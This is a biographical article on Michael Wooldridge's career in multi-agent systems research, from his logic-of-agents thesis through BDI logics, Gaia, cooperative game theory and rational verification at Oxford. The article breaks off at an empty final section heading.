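# Michael Wooldridge: his career in artificial intelligence, from agent theory to Oxford

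## Education, first posts and the definition of an agent, 1989 to 1999

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist who helped found the study of multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence. He is the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Oxford and a Senior Research Fellow at Hertford College, according to his Oxford page, *Michael Wooldridge*. He won the British Computer Society's Lovelace Medal in 2020.

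In this field, an agent is a computer system that acts on someone's behalf, working out for itself the steps needed to reach the goal its user sets. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact, often with different goals because they may work for different people. In a 2020 interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Wooldridge said that assistants such as Siri had made single software agents commonplace, but that they did not deal with one another as he and his colleagues had expected. For example, he asked why his Siri should not directly contact the Siri of someone he wanted to meet.

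The two assistants would then have to agree on a time, and their owners might want different ones. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where the result of each choice depends on what others choose. Wooldridge began to work on it seriously only after 2000. In the 1990s he worked mainly with logic, and on the more basic questions of what an agent is and how a designer can state exactly what a group of agents should do.

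### A doctorate on the logic of agents

Wooldridge took a BSc at Wolverhampton Polytechnic in 1989 and then moved to the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) for a PhD under Gregory O'Hare. He submitted his thesis, *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, on 4 September 1992 and defended it on 23 October, according to its opening pages. Some accounts wrongly date the PhD to 1991. In the acknowledgements, he says the thesis would not exist without the technical help of the computer scientist Michael Fisher.

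When several programs run at once, each with partial information, even their builders struggle to follow what is going on. Other researchers had asked for better displays and debugging tools. Wooldridge wanted a formal language in which a designer could specify how such a system should behave and, eventually, prove that it does.

Two existing kinds of logic looked promising, but neither fitted. The logics of belief that philosophers and AI researchers had developed mostly relied on "possible worlds". Wooldridge illustrated the idea with a game of gin rummy. A player who holds the ace of spades could list every possible deal of the pack and strike out those in which somebody else has that card. She believes whatever is true in every remaining deal. This is mathematically neat, but it makes her a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs. No real program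 can do this. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, later pointed out an absurd consequence, that anyone who knows the basic axioms of arithmetic must also know Fermat's last theorem. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

The other candidate was temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs that run indefinitely. It handled time well, but its models typically followed a program instruction by instruction, which is far too detailed for describing what an agent believes or whom it has asked for help.

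Wooldridge's solution borrowed from both. For belief he adopted Kurt Konolige's deduction model, in which an agent has a base set of formulas, Δ, and its own set of deduction rules, ρ. The agent believes a formula φ when it can derive φ from Δ using only the rules in ρ, written Δ ⊢ρ φ. If the rules are weak, the agent fails to derive some consequences of its beliefs, as real programs do.

Messages were defined just as concretely, each with a sender, a recipient and some content. An agent may not send a message to itself, because it could then rewrite its own beliefs. The recipient interprets each message using its existing beliefs and then revises them by its own rule, so a sender can try to influence another agent's beliefs but cannot change them directly.

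Each agent repeats a fixed cycle in which it interprets incoming messages, revises its beliefs, draws what conclusions it can, sends a message and performs an internal action. The history of all the agents' beliefs, messages and actions over these cycles is a "run" of the system, and the runs provide the logic's timeline. In the simplest version, time has a first moment, advances in discrete steps and never ends. The formula (Bel i φ) means that agent i believes φ at a given moment, and (Send i j φ) means that i sends j a message with content φ. Temporal operators such as ◊, "now or at some later time", can be applied to these formulas.

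One of the worked examples shows what all this is for. In an experimental system called FELINE, several expert programs share out a problem by asking each other whether particular hypotheses are true. Among the rules that Wooldridge wrote for it is this one:

Request(i, j, h) ⇒ ◊ ∃v Response(j, i, h, v)

Under one rule, if agent i asks agent j about hypothesis h, j will eventually reply with some value v. Two other rules forbid unrequested replies and forbid an agent to report a value it does not believe. In a different example, Wooldridge derived in fourteen lines that an agent that receives a certain request will eventually send what the other agent wanted.

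Wooldridge pointed out most of the thesis's limits himself. He left out physical actions, did not show that his axioms were complete, and assumed that agents choose what to do by some unspecified procedure. The last gap seems the most important given his later work. FELINE's agents answer requests because the specification obliges them to. An assistant with a different owner might have good reason to refuse or bargain, and the logic does not specify when it would. Wooldridge mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had begun to use game theory to analyse negotiation.

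### "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice"

Wooldridge was a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University from 1992 to 1996. His long collaboration with Nicholas Jennings, of Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, began in these years. Jennings had just written a doctoral thesis on a related subject, *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992). The two wrote a survey of the field for a 1994 workshop, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, and expanded it into "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice", which appeared in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1995.

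Wooldridge and Jennings open with three scenes from an imagined future. Air-traffic control fails in the country of Ruritania, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate to handle the flights. A digital assistant sorts its owner's email and news, then obtains a relevant report after consulting other assistants. An assistant starts looking into travel, without being asked, when a conference accepts its owner's paper. At the time, the consultancy Ovum predicted an agent industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. But there was no agreed definition of an agent, and Wooldridge and Jennings worried that the word might become meaningless.

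They separated two usages. The "weak" notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, covers any hardware or (more often) software system with four properties:

- *Autonomy*: it runs without people or other systems directly intervening, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- *Social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language.
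- *Reactivity*: it perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in good time.
- *Pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

A room thermostat has two of the four properties, reactivity and a weak form of autonomy. It is reactive because it senses the temperature and switches the heating accordingly. It is autonomous in that it runs without supervision, though its control over its own state is limited to a single switch. It has no social ability unless its signal to the boiler counts as a language. Pro-activeness is more arguable. Holding a room at 20 degrees looks like pursuing a goal, but the thermostat only responds to changes in temperature and will not start heating early for expected guests.

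By contrast, a meeting-scheduling program of the kind Wooldridge described to ACM has all four properties. It proposes times to the other person's scheduler, detects when a new appointment conflicts with the agreed hour, and can suggest an alternative before its owner has seen the clash. It does all this without needing approval for each message.

So the weak notion separates these two cases, but it works less well for ordinary background software. A mail server runs unattended, exchanges messages with other servers in a set protocol, responds when mail arrives and tries again later if a delivery fails, so it seems to have all four properties. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing a weak agent as something like a Unix process, and they quote other researchers who allowed that an agent might be as simple as a subroutine. The objection that the definition lets in almost any program is a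 serious one.

Wooldridge and Jennings had met a version of this problem in the workshop survey, where they considered defining agents by autonomous, rational action and found that even a transistor would qualify. Requiring "high-level" symbolic reasoning would exclude transistors and thermostats, but it would also exclude Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without such reasoning. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore rejected that condition as well.

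Their 1995 answer is partly that disagreement over terminology need not matter much if people are building useful applications. The more substantial part draws on a stronger notion of agency, common among AI researchers. In this stronger sense, an agent has the four properties and is also a system that its designers describe or build using mental concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had coined the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

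Taken alone, that test is no stricter, because almost anything can be described in mental terms. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, had pointed out that a light switch can be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description is coherent but useless, since anyone who knows roughly how a switch works has a simpler one. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore define an agent as a system whose *simplest* consistent description requires mental terms. This excludes the thermostat, because "it closes the circuit below 20 degrees" fully describes what it does. The scheduler still qualifies, because "it believes she is busy on Tuesday" is a far handier explanation of its behaviour than a trace of its code.

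This condition handles the light switch well, but it makes whether something counts as an agent depend partly on who is describing it. An engineer who maintains the mail server will see a program, while a new user may find it easier to talk about what it "wants". The authors come close to accepting this when they remark that people need mental explanations less as they learn more about a system. The condition also leaves the weak notion as broad as before.

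The rest of the survey divides the field into agent theories, architectures and languages. Agent theories specify what properties an agent should have and supply a formalism for reasoning about them, as Wooldridge's thesis had done. Architectures are designs for software or hardware that would meet such a specification. Agent languages are programming languages for writing agents, and may include some of the theorists' ideas.

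Wooldridge and Jennings judged that it was not yet practical to turn a theory into a working agent in the obvious way, by giving the agent the theory in logical form and letting it prove theorems about what to do next. No procedure can decide every question in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, and adding belief, desire and time makes the problem harder. Even when an answer exists, the agent may not find it soon enough to act on it.

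### Beliefs, desires and intentions

According to the survey, the popular approach at the time was the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by what it believes, wants and has committed itself to doing. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff had built a logic with these three attitudes as its basic elements. In their logic, time branches into many possible futures, so it can relate the futures an agent believes possible to those it wants and those it intends.

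Unlike a desire, an intention commits an agent to a plan. Suppose the scheduler believes that both people are free on Tuesday morning and Thursday afternoon. It wants a meeting this week, and it also wants to keep its owner's mornings clear. These desires may conflict, and the scheduler can hold them all without acting on any. Once it settles on Thursday at three, it has an intention. It must then work out how to arrange the meeting (book a room, notify the other scheduler), and it can disregard new options that clash with the plan. It also sticks with the plan. In a closely related theory by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, an agent keeps such a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

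An agent does not necessarily intend every side effect it expects. A person may intend to visit the dentist and expect pain without intending the pain. The possible-worlds approach has trouble with this because an agent with a goal seems to acquire all the logical consequences of that goal as further goals. The approach makes believers logically omniscient for much the same reason.

Researchers also used BDI to design agents. Wooldridge and Jennings describe an architecture called IRMA, which Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published in 1988. It stores beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, together with a library of plans. One component looks for plans that would carry out the current intentions, and another monitors the surroundings for new opportunities. Because the agent has limited time to reason, a filter then discards options inconsistent with what it already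 intends, and the agent deliberates only over the rest.

The authors wrote that nobody had given a satisfactory formal account of how intention relates to action, because an intention makes an action more likely without guaranteeing it. They also thought it an open question whether belief, desire and intention were the right three attitudes.

In 2008 the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems gave the survey a special recognition in its award for influential papers. In its citation for Wooldridge as a fellow, the Royal Academy of Engineering describes the survey as the defining publication of the field.

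### Zuno, Queen Mary and AgentLink

In 1996 Wooldridge left Manchester for industry. He was a software architect at Zuno, a Mitsubishi Electric venture that worked on digital libraries, from 1996 to 1997, according to *Michael Wooldridge*, his entry at the European scholarly academy Academia Europaea. Zuno's agent group was based in Ealing, west London. Writing from there, Ferguson and Wooldridge argued in *Paying Their Way* (1997) that digital libraries would find their commercial market in knowledge management, which they expected to be the decisive application of the coming decade.

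A Zuno job advertisement from July 1997, *Agent Employment Opportunities*, gives an idea of the product. It describes agents as "smart assistants in an information economy" that would search for, analyse and route information for their users. The second scene in the 1995 survey has a similar assistant, which sorts the news and fetches a report.

Wooldridge returned to academia in 1997 at Queen Mary and Westfield College, as a lecturer and then, from 1998 to 1999, as a reader, a rank just below professor. He was now in the same department as Jennings. In *The cooperative problem-solving process*, the two modelled cooperation from the point when one agent recognises that others could help with one of its goals through to action as a team. They examined what beliefs and intentions lead an agent to ask for help or give it, whereas Wooldridge's thesis had specified what agents do once they are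 working together.

In 1997, he founded AgentLink, a research network for agent-based computing that the European Commission funded as one of its Networks of Excellence. In May 1998, he was programme chair of the Second International Conference on Autonomous Agents, in Minneapolis.

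## Liverpool: the textbook and the turn to game theory, 2000 to 2012

Wooldridge moved to the University of Liverpool as a professor of computer science in 2000 and stayed for twelve years. He headed the department from 2001 to 2005, and later headed the school that combined it with electrical engineering and electronics.

Sources disagree about the dates of that second term, but it most likely ran from 2008 to 2011. Those are the dates in a 2014 University of Oxford notice, *Computer Science welcomes new Head of Department*. Wooldridge's entry at Academia Europaea gives 2008 to 2012, and a 2024 biography of him gives 2007 to 2011. However, the University of Liverpool's *Department of Computer Science* dates the department's membership of the school only from 2011, which may refer to a later reorganisation.

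The department made some clear gains in these years. Michael Fisher, whose help Wooldridge had acknowledged in his thesis, arrived in January 2001 to head the logic group, according to *Personal Background*, Fisher's University of Liverpool page. In April 2006 the department moved to the centre of the campus after a £5 million refurbishment. According to the University of Liverpool's *Research*, the department received a grade 5 in the national Research Assessment Exercise in 2001, and 75% of its research was placed in the top two grades in 2008. Liverpool tied for tenth among 81 institutions in *RAE 2008* (2008), a University of Essex table of the 2008 results. The 2001 grade came too early for Wooldridge's headship to have affected it much. His headship could have contributed more to the 2008 result, though that reflects the work of the whole department.

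### A logic of rational agents

Wooldridge's *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, published in June 2000, continues his work of the 1990s. He explains the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model and then develops a logic for it, called LORA (Logic of Rational Agents).

LORA keeps the thesis's (Bel i φ) and adds (Des i φ) and (Int i φ) for what agent i desires and intends. As Andrew (2002) explains in a review also called *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, LORA treats the past as a single sequence of events and the future as a tree of possibilities, with some branches depending on what the agent does. A formula can therefore express that something happens on every future path, or on at least one. The book's later chapters deal with groups, including what their members jointly believe and how they communicate and cooperate.

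Wooldridge spends a chapter on how the three attitudes should constrain one another. A reader's extracts from it, *Notes taken from 'Reasoning About Rational Agents' (2000), by Michael Wooldridge* (2007), include this candidate rule:

(Int i φ) ⇒ ¬(Des i ¬φ)

In words, if agent i intends φ, then i does not desire that φ be false. Under this rule, a scheduling assistant that intends to hold a meeting on Thursday cannot also want there to be no meeting that day. Wooldridge thought the rule was reasonable in some circumstances but not all. An agent sometimes has to reconsider its plans, and to do so it must consider options that conflict with them. If everyone becomes free on Wednesday, the assistant should at least be able to want the earlier slot instead.

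He rejected other candidates outright, including (Int i φ) ⇒ (Bel i φ), under which an agent believes that whatever it intends will happen. Someone who intends to write a book, for example, thinks success is possible but not inevitable. The reverse rule, that an agent intends everything it believes, is worse, since there is no point in committing effort to something already true. *Logical Foundations*, a set of slides for his later textbook, gives a weaker condition, that an agent should believe its intention succeeds in at least one possible future.

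Allen (2001), in another review titled *Reasoning About Rational Agents*, objected that LORA's agents never contradict themselves and are logically omniscient. Wooldridge had designed his thesis to avoid this. Allen found it hard to reconcile with the book's stated aim of describing agents with limited capacities, and complained that Wooldridge did little to defend it. The objection seems right to me for descriptions of real programs, though an idealised logic can still serve as a standard for judging them.

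Allen also noted, as Wooldridge had himself, that LORA specifies how a rational agent should behave without showing how to build one.

Game theory has only a small place in the book. According to Andrew, Wooldridge values its results but thinks they do not give agents enough flexibility by themselves.

### Gaia, a method for designing agent systems

Wooldridge also worked on the more practical problem of how a software engineer should design a system of agents. In *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (May 1999), Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny proposed treating the system as an organisation. A company has roles such as president and salesperson regardless of who fills them, and one person may fill several. Similarly, the designer first works out which roles the system needs, then decides which agents will perform them. The method got its name, Gaia, in a journal article,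 *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000).

Their running example is a role called CoffeeFiller, which keeps a coffee pot full for a group of workers. It has permission to read whether the machine is full or empty, and to change the stock level. It also has protocols, which are set patterns of interaction such as filling the machine or telling the workers about fresh coffee. Finally, it has responsibilities. Some of these are things the role must keep doing, which the designer writes as a cycle:

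CoffeeFiller = (Fill · InformWorkers · CheckStock · AwaitEmpty)^ω

The dots mean "followed by", and ω means that the cycle repeats forever. Other responsibilities are conditions that must always hold. Here, the stock of coffee must never run out.

Once the roles are complete, the designer groups them into types of agent, lists the services each type provides and records which types communicate. Gaia does not cover how an agent works internally.

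Wooldridge and colleagues intended Gaia for systems of fewer than 100 agents and excluded those where "true conflict" was possible. They assumed that the designer wants the best result for the whole system, even if some parts do worse. This makes sense for a company automating its own business processes, which was their case study, but much less sense for two scheduling assistants with different owners, since neither owner has agreed to accept a bad time for the good of the system. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge later extended Gaia to open systems, which agents from different designers may join.

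### What groups can know and bring about

Conflict has a more definite place in the logic that Wooldridge developed with Wiebe van der Hoek, who held posts at Utrecht and Liverpool. In July 2002, *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) combined alternating-time temporal logic, a logic of what groups can achieve, with operators for what their members know. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman had devised alternating-time temporal logic, and van der Hoek and Wooldridge called the combination ATEL.

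The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩◊φ means that the agents in group G can cooperate to make φ true eventually. In the exact definition, each agent has a set of choices at every moment, and everyone's choices together determine what happens next. A strategy is a rule that picks one of an agent's choices after any possible history. The formula is true if the members of G have strategies, one each, that together lead to φ whatever the other agents do, even if those agents are indifferent or hostile.

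Adding knowledge makes it possible to describe a secure message. Write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ" and ○ for "at the next moment". Then one requirement is:

(Kᵢφ ∧ ¬Kⱼφ ∧ ¬Kₕφ) ⇒ ⟨⟨i, j⟩⟩○(Kᵢφ ∧ Kⱼφ ∧ ¬Kₕφ)

If i knows a secret that neither j nor h knows, then i and j can ensure that at the next moment j knows it and h still does not. The logic also covers common knowledge, where everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

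The paper's practical purpose was planning. To find out whether a group has a plan for telling j the secret, a program can check whether the corresponding formula is true in a model of the system. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the model, and they tried an example on an existing checker called MOCHA. However, the model lists every state the system could be in, and that list can become enormous, since even twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings.

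Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's definition of ability also has a problem. It lets a strategy depend on the actual state of the world, including facts the agent does not know. In their example, Bob can open a safe if he knows the combination. But under their definition he counts as able to open it even if he doesn't, because some strategy enters the right digits. The slides for *Logical Foundations* describe an older definition, by Robert Moore, that avoids this by requiring the agent to know which action will work. Jamroga and van der Hoek later re-examined ATEL for agents that act under uncertainty. Ågotnes, who also wrote several papers with Wooldridge and van der Hoek, showed that a formula they had suggested for one link between knowledge and available actions did not capture it.

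Even with a better definition of ability, ATEL describes only what a group could do. Whether the group's members would choose to cooperate depends on what each wants and what they would have to give up to cooperate.

### Cooperative games and the core

Wooldridge, van der Hoek, Paul Dunne and Sarit Kraus added goals and costs in "Cooperative Boolean Games", which won the best paper award at the field's main conference in 2008. The conference received 721 submissions, according to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool wins AAMAS Best Paper Award for 2nd Year Running* (2009). In these games each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, expressed as a logical formula over all the variables. Its first priority is to achieve the goal, and its second is to keep its costs down. It usually needs partners to achieve the goal, and it prefers partners who leave it with lower costs.

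Cooperative game theory deals with such situations more generally. It assumes that groups can make binding agreements, and is used to work out which groups will form and how they will share what they earn. In October 2011, Wooldridge published the book *Computational Aspects of Cooperative Game Theory* with Georgios Chalkiadakis and Edith Elkind.

A central idea in this theory is the core, the set of ways to share the earnings that give no group a reason to break away. Suppose there are three agents. One alone earns nothing, any two can earn 90 together, and all three can earn 120. An equal split of the 120 gives each agent 40, but any two could leave and earn 90 together instead of 80.

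No other split works either. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three shares. To keep every pair from leaving, the shares must satisfy:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 90  
x₁ + x₃ ≥ 90  
x₂ + x₃ ≥ 90

Each share appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 270. The shares must therefore total at least 135, but the agents have only 120, so the core is empty even though all three together earn more than any pair. If two agents leave and take 45 each, the third can offer one of them 50 to switch and keep 40 instead of getting nothing.

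If all three together could earn 135, the only stable split would be 45 each. Every pair would then have exactly the 90 it could earn elsewhere, and anyone who took more than 45 would leave the other two with less than 90.

With three agents, these checks take a minute by hand. With 30, each agent can be in or out of a group, which gives 2³⁰ − 1 (1,073,741,823) non-empty groups, any of which might have a reason to break away. Just writing down what each group could earn, at one group a second, would take about 34 years, and each extra agent doubles the work. Economists can define the core without considering how long this takes, but anyone writing a program to find a stable agreement has to consider it.

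One response is to look for games with a short description. In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, and a group wins if its total weight reaches or exceeds a given quota. Thirty weights and a quota therefore describe a game with 30 agents. Wooldridge studied these games in a 2009 article with Elkind, Leslie Ann Goldberg and Paul Goldberg. The publication list in Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge* includes this article and many others on coalitions.

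A game with a short description can still be hard to analyse. Suppose three agents have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and a group needs a total weight of at least 3 to win. The winning groups are the first agent with either of the others, and all three together. The first agent is essential to three winning groups and each of the others to only one, although the first has just twice the weight of either. The Banzhaf index measures an agent's influence by counting the winning groups to which it is essential, and this count can become very long as agents are added.

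Wooldridge, van der Hoek, Ågotnes and Moshe Tennenholtz applied the index to rules of behaviour for agents in "Power in Normative Systems", which won the conference's best paper award in 2009. They wanted to measure how much the success of a set of rules depends on each agent, so that a designer could avoid making any agent a single point of failure. They found that computing the index is generally #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a very large class of counting problems, but they identified cases where it is easy.

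Wooldridge did not abandon the BDI model for this work. *Intentions in Equilibrium*, a 2010 conference paper, combines it with game theory.

### *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*

Wooldridge's textbook first appeared in March 2002, at 367 pages, and a 484-page second edition followed in May 2009. Chinese and Greek translations of the first edition came out in between. Hertford College, which has reason to be generous because Wooldridge is now a fellow there, credits the book with having "largely defined and systematised" the field. The book gave students a single route through material that had come from logic, software engineering and economics.

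The first edition starts with individual agents and the main ways of building them, including logical deduction and the BDI model. It then covers how agents interact, reach agreements, communicate and work together, followed by design methods and applications. Logic comes last, in chapter 12, so a student can learn what agents do before meeting the formal theory.

The second edition reflects the change in Wooldridge's research. Voting, coalitions, auctions and bargaining now have separate chapters, and logic comes later, in chapter 17. The slides for that chapter open with the question of why anyone should bother with theory, given that formal methods have arguably had little effect on how people write software. The answer given is that unless an agent language or tool has a precise meaning, nobody can be sure what it is doing or why it works.

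The slides then show why ordinary logic is a poor fit for beliefs. In their example, Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so ordinary logic lets us replace one name with the other. But Janine may never have heard of Jupiter, in which case it is wrong to conclude that she believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter.

The book is still used in teaching. In *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, Leuştean (2024) assigned the second edition and Wooldridge's slides for a master's course in the 2024–25 academic year.

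### Awards and offices

In 2006 Wooldridge won the ACM Autonomous Agents Research Award, which goes to researchers whose current work is influencing the field. Jennings had won it three years earlier. According to IFAAMAS's *Announcement of the Winner of 2006 ACM/SIGART Autonomous Agents Research Award*, the selection committee cited his contributions to the logical foundations of multi-agent systems, especially theories of cooperation, teamwork and communication. It also cited his work on computational complexity and on software engineering with agents, and his service to the research community. The committee did not mention game theory by name, and his two prize-winning papers on coalitions and power were still to come. His award lecture was called "With a Little Help from my Friends: On the Logic and Complexity of Cooperation".

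Wooldridge was president of IFAAMAS, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems, from 2007 to 2009. The foundation runs AAMAS, the field's main conference, which began in 2002 as a merger of three earlier meetings. He had already written for one of these and chaired the programme of another. He was general chair of AAMAS in Melbourne in 2003 and a programme chair in Utrecht in 2005, and he co-edited the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* from 2003 to 2009.

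The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI, then called ECCAI) elected him a fellow in 2007, followed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008 and the British society for AI and the simulation of behaviour (AISB) in 2009. In October 2011 he won a large European Research Council grant, and on 1 June 2012 he left Liverpool for Oxford.

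## Oxford: research, head of department and two presidencies, 2012 to 2021

Wooldridge joined the University of Oxford as a professor of computer science on 1 June 2012. His European Research Council project, "Reasoning about Computational Economies" (RACE), started the same day and ran until 31 May 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Reasoning about Computational Economies*. The grant was in euros, although the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool University Professor awarded £2million ERC Advanced Grant* (2011) gives its value in pounds. The EU contributed €2,129,617, according to *Reasoning About Computational Economies* in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

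In the RACE project, a computational economy is a computer system whose parts selfishly pursue their own goals. Wooldridge's earlier methods did not fully cover such systems. Gaia excluded true conflict, and ATEL described what a group of agents could bring about but not what its members would choose to do. For RACE, he proposed to build software that takes those choices into account.

### Checking what self-interested agents will do

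Engineers often test software by model checking, the method that van der Hoek and Wooldridge had used for planning. A checker searches a model of the program for a run that breaks a property written in temporal logic. For example, engineers check the formula G¬crash, where G means "always", to show that a program never crashes.

In *Rational Verification* (2016), Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues argued that this is not enough for a multi-agent system. The agents work for different people, so there is no single description of correct behaviour to check against. Some possible runs will also never happen, because they would require an agent to act against its own interests. Their example is eBay, where bidders may bid at any time before the deadline but often wait until the last moment, a tactic known as sniping that a designer would not predict from the rules alone.

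Their alternative, rational verification, is to check only the runs in which the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that two agents each pick one of two radio channels, A or B. Each scores 1 if they pick different channels and 0 if they collide:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
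| Agent 1 picks B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are collisions, so an ordinary model checker would report that "no collision" can fail. But neither collision is an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its score from 0 to 1 by moving to the other channel. When the agents are on different channels, each scores 1 and would drop to 0 by moving. "No collision" therefore holds in every equilibrium.

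It still holds if the agents choose repeatedly and each wants never to collide. If one agent follows a fixed rule, the other can work out which channel that agent will use next and choose the free one. So if a pair of rules leads to a collision, each agent has a reason to change its rule.

All this assumes that the agents play pure strategies, meaning that they do not choose at random. If each picks its channel by tossing a fair coin, each has an even chance of a clear channel whichever one it picks. Neither gains by changing, so this is also an equilibrium, and the agents collide half the time. Wooldridge and colleagues left random strategies to future work. The equilibrium with the agents on different channels also does not show how they would get there without communicating.

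For the general definition, let M be a system of n agents. Each agent i has a strategy σᵢ, and together the strategies produce a single run, ρ(σ₁, …, σₙ). The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent prefers the run that would result from changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Writing NE(M) for the set of all equilibria and ⊨ for "satisfies", there are two main problems to solve for a property φ:

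E-Nash: is there some σ in NE(M) such that ρ(σ) ⊨ φ?  
A-Nash: does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ for every σ in NE(M)?

For "no collision", the answer to both questions is yes. The answers differ in the paper's own case study, in which two agents share files. At each step, each agent either uploads or downloads, and a download works only if the other agent is uploading. Each agent wants to keep receiving files forever. If they take turns, both succeed and neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to download forever, because an agent that started uploading would help the other and still receive nothing. So the property "both agents keep receiving files" holds in some equilibria but not all.

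An equilibrium can also depend on a threat. Suppose both agents upload at the first step, both download at the next, and keep alternating, so neither ever receives anything. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because either agent could start with a download instead and succeed at every second step. They become an equilibrium if each agent also stops uploading for good as soon as the other departs from this pattern.

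Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* to find equilibria for one class of goals. For each agent, a program first finds the states from which all the others, acting together, could stop that agent from reaching its goal. The program then looks for a run in which any agent that misses its goal could only ever deviate into a state where the others can still stop it. An equilibrium exists exactly when there is such a run.

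The project's first tool, EAGLE, could only check whether strategies supplied by the user formed an equilibrium. Its successor, EVE, finds equilibria itself by converting the problem into a collection of two-player games (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, 2020). It can then check whether a property holds in some or all equilibria and write out a strategy for each agent. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists EVE among the results of RACE, along with the mathematical theory and the core algorithms.

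### Costs and assumptions

When goals and properties can be any formula of linear temporal logic, the standard logic for single runs, both E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input, and no algorithm can avoid such growth. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take about four seconds to do 2 to the power of 2⁵ steps and about 585 years to do 2 to the power of 2⁶. Ordinary model checking in the same logic is much easier, since it needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

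The 2022 paper reduced the computation time by restricting the formulas to GR(1). These formulas have the form "if certain things keep happening, then certain other things keep happening", which covers many practical requirements, including the goals in the file-sharing example. If the goals and the property are all GR(1) formulas, the time needed is polynomial for any fixed number of agents. The improvement does not extend to requirements that GR(1) cannot express.

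A designer also has to decide what to do when a system has several equilibria and some are bad. Wooldridge had earlier studied how taxes could steer agents away from bad outcomes. In the file-sharing example, a small charge for each download would upset the equilibrium in which both agents only download, because an agent that receives nothing anyway would save money by uploading. Binding agreements would also upset it, since both agents would do better by agreeing to take turns. *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Wooldridge co-wrote, describes a version of the method, based on the core, for cases where agents can make binding agreements.

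Other systems have no equilibrium. If the second radio agent is a jammer whose goal is to collide, one of the two can always do better by switching channels. A-Nash then gives a misleading answer, because "no collision" and "always a collision" both count as true of every equilibrium when there are none, so a user has to check first that an equilibrium exists. For some of these games, Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, instead checks the property against every response that is as rational as possible.

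The assumption that agents are perfectly rational is harder to remove. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that people do not behave this way, and in 2021 they knew of no work that had adapted the method to systems that include people. They also note that most of the theory assumes a fully known environment, whereas agents increasingly learn and change their strategies. If agents cannot see everything relevant, the problem can become undecidable even with only three agents, meaning that no program can solve every case. The method therefore suits small, well-understood protocols much better than open networks of software written by strangers.

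### Head of department, and a later chair

Wooldridge succeeded Bill Roscoe as head of Oxford's Department of Computer Science on 1 October 2014, with Peter Jeavons and Joel Ouaknine as his deputies. The department had 52 academic staff and more than 80 researchers at about that time. He remained head until 2021. Any 2018 end date given for his term probably comes from confusion with the sabbatical he took that year, since he was still head when he won the Lovelace Medal in 2020.

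It is hard to tell how much difference he made as head of department. Times Higher Education ranked Oxford first in the world for computer science every year from 2019 to 2026. The run began while he was head but continued for years after he stepped down, so it is weak evidence about his leadership. The results of the 2014 national research assessment came out in December, two months into his term, but they are also weak evidence because universities had submitted their work the year before.

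Wooldridge became Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, his present title, three years after his headship ended. He is the first holder of the chair, which is a permanent research post, unlike the limited-term headship. Michael and Hilary Ashall donated money for the chair, and the university matched it from its own endowment fund, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* (2024). Leslie Ann Goldberg, one of his co-authors on weighted voting games, now heads the department.

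### Two presidencies and the honours of 2015

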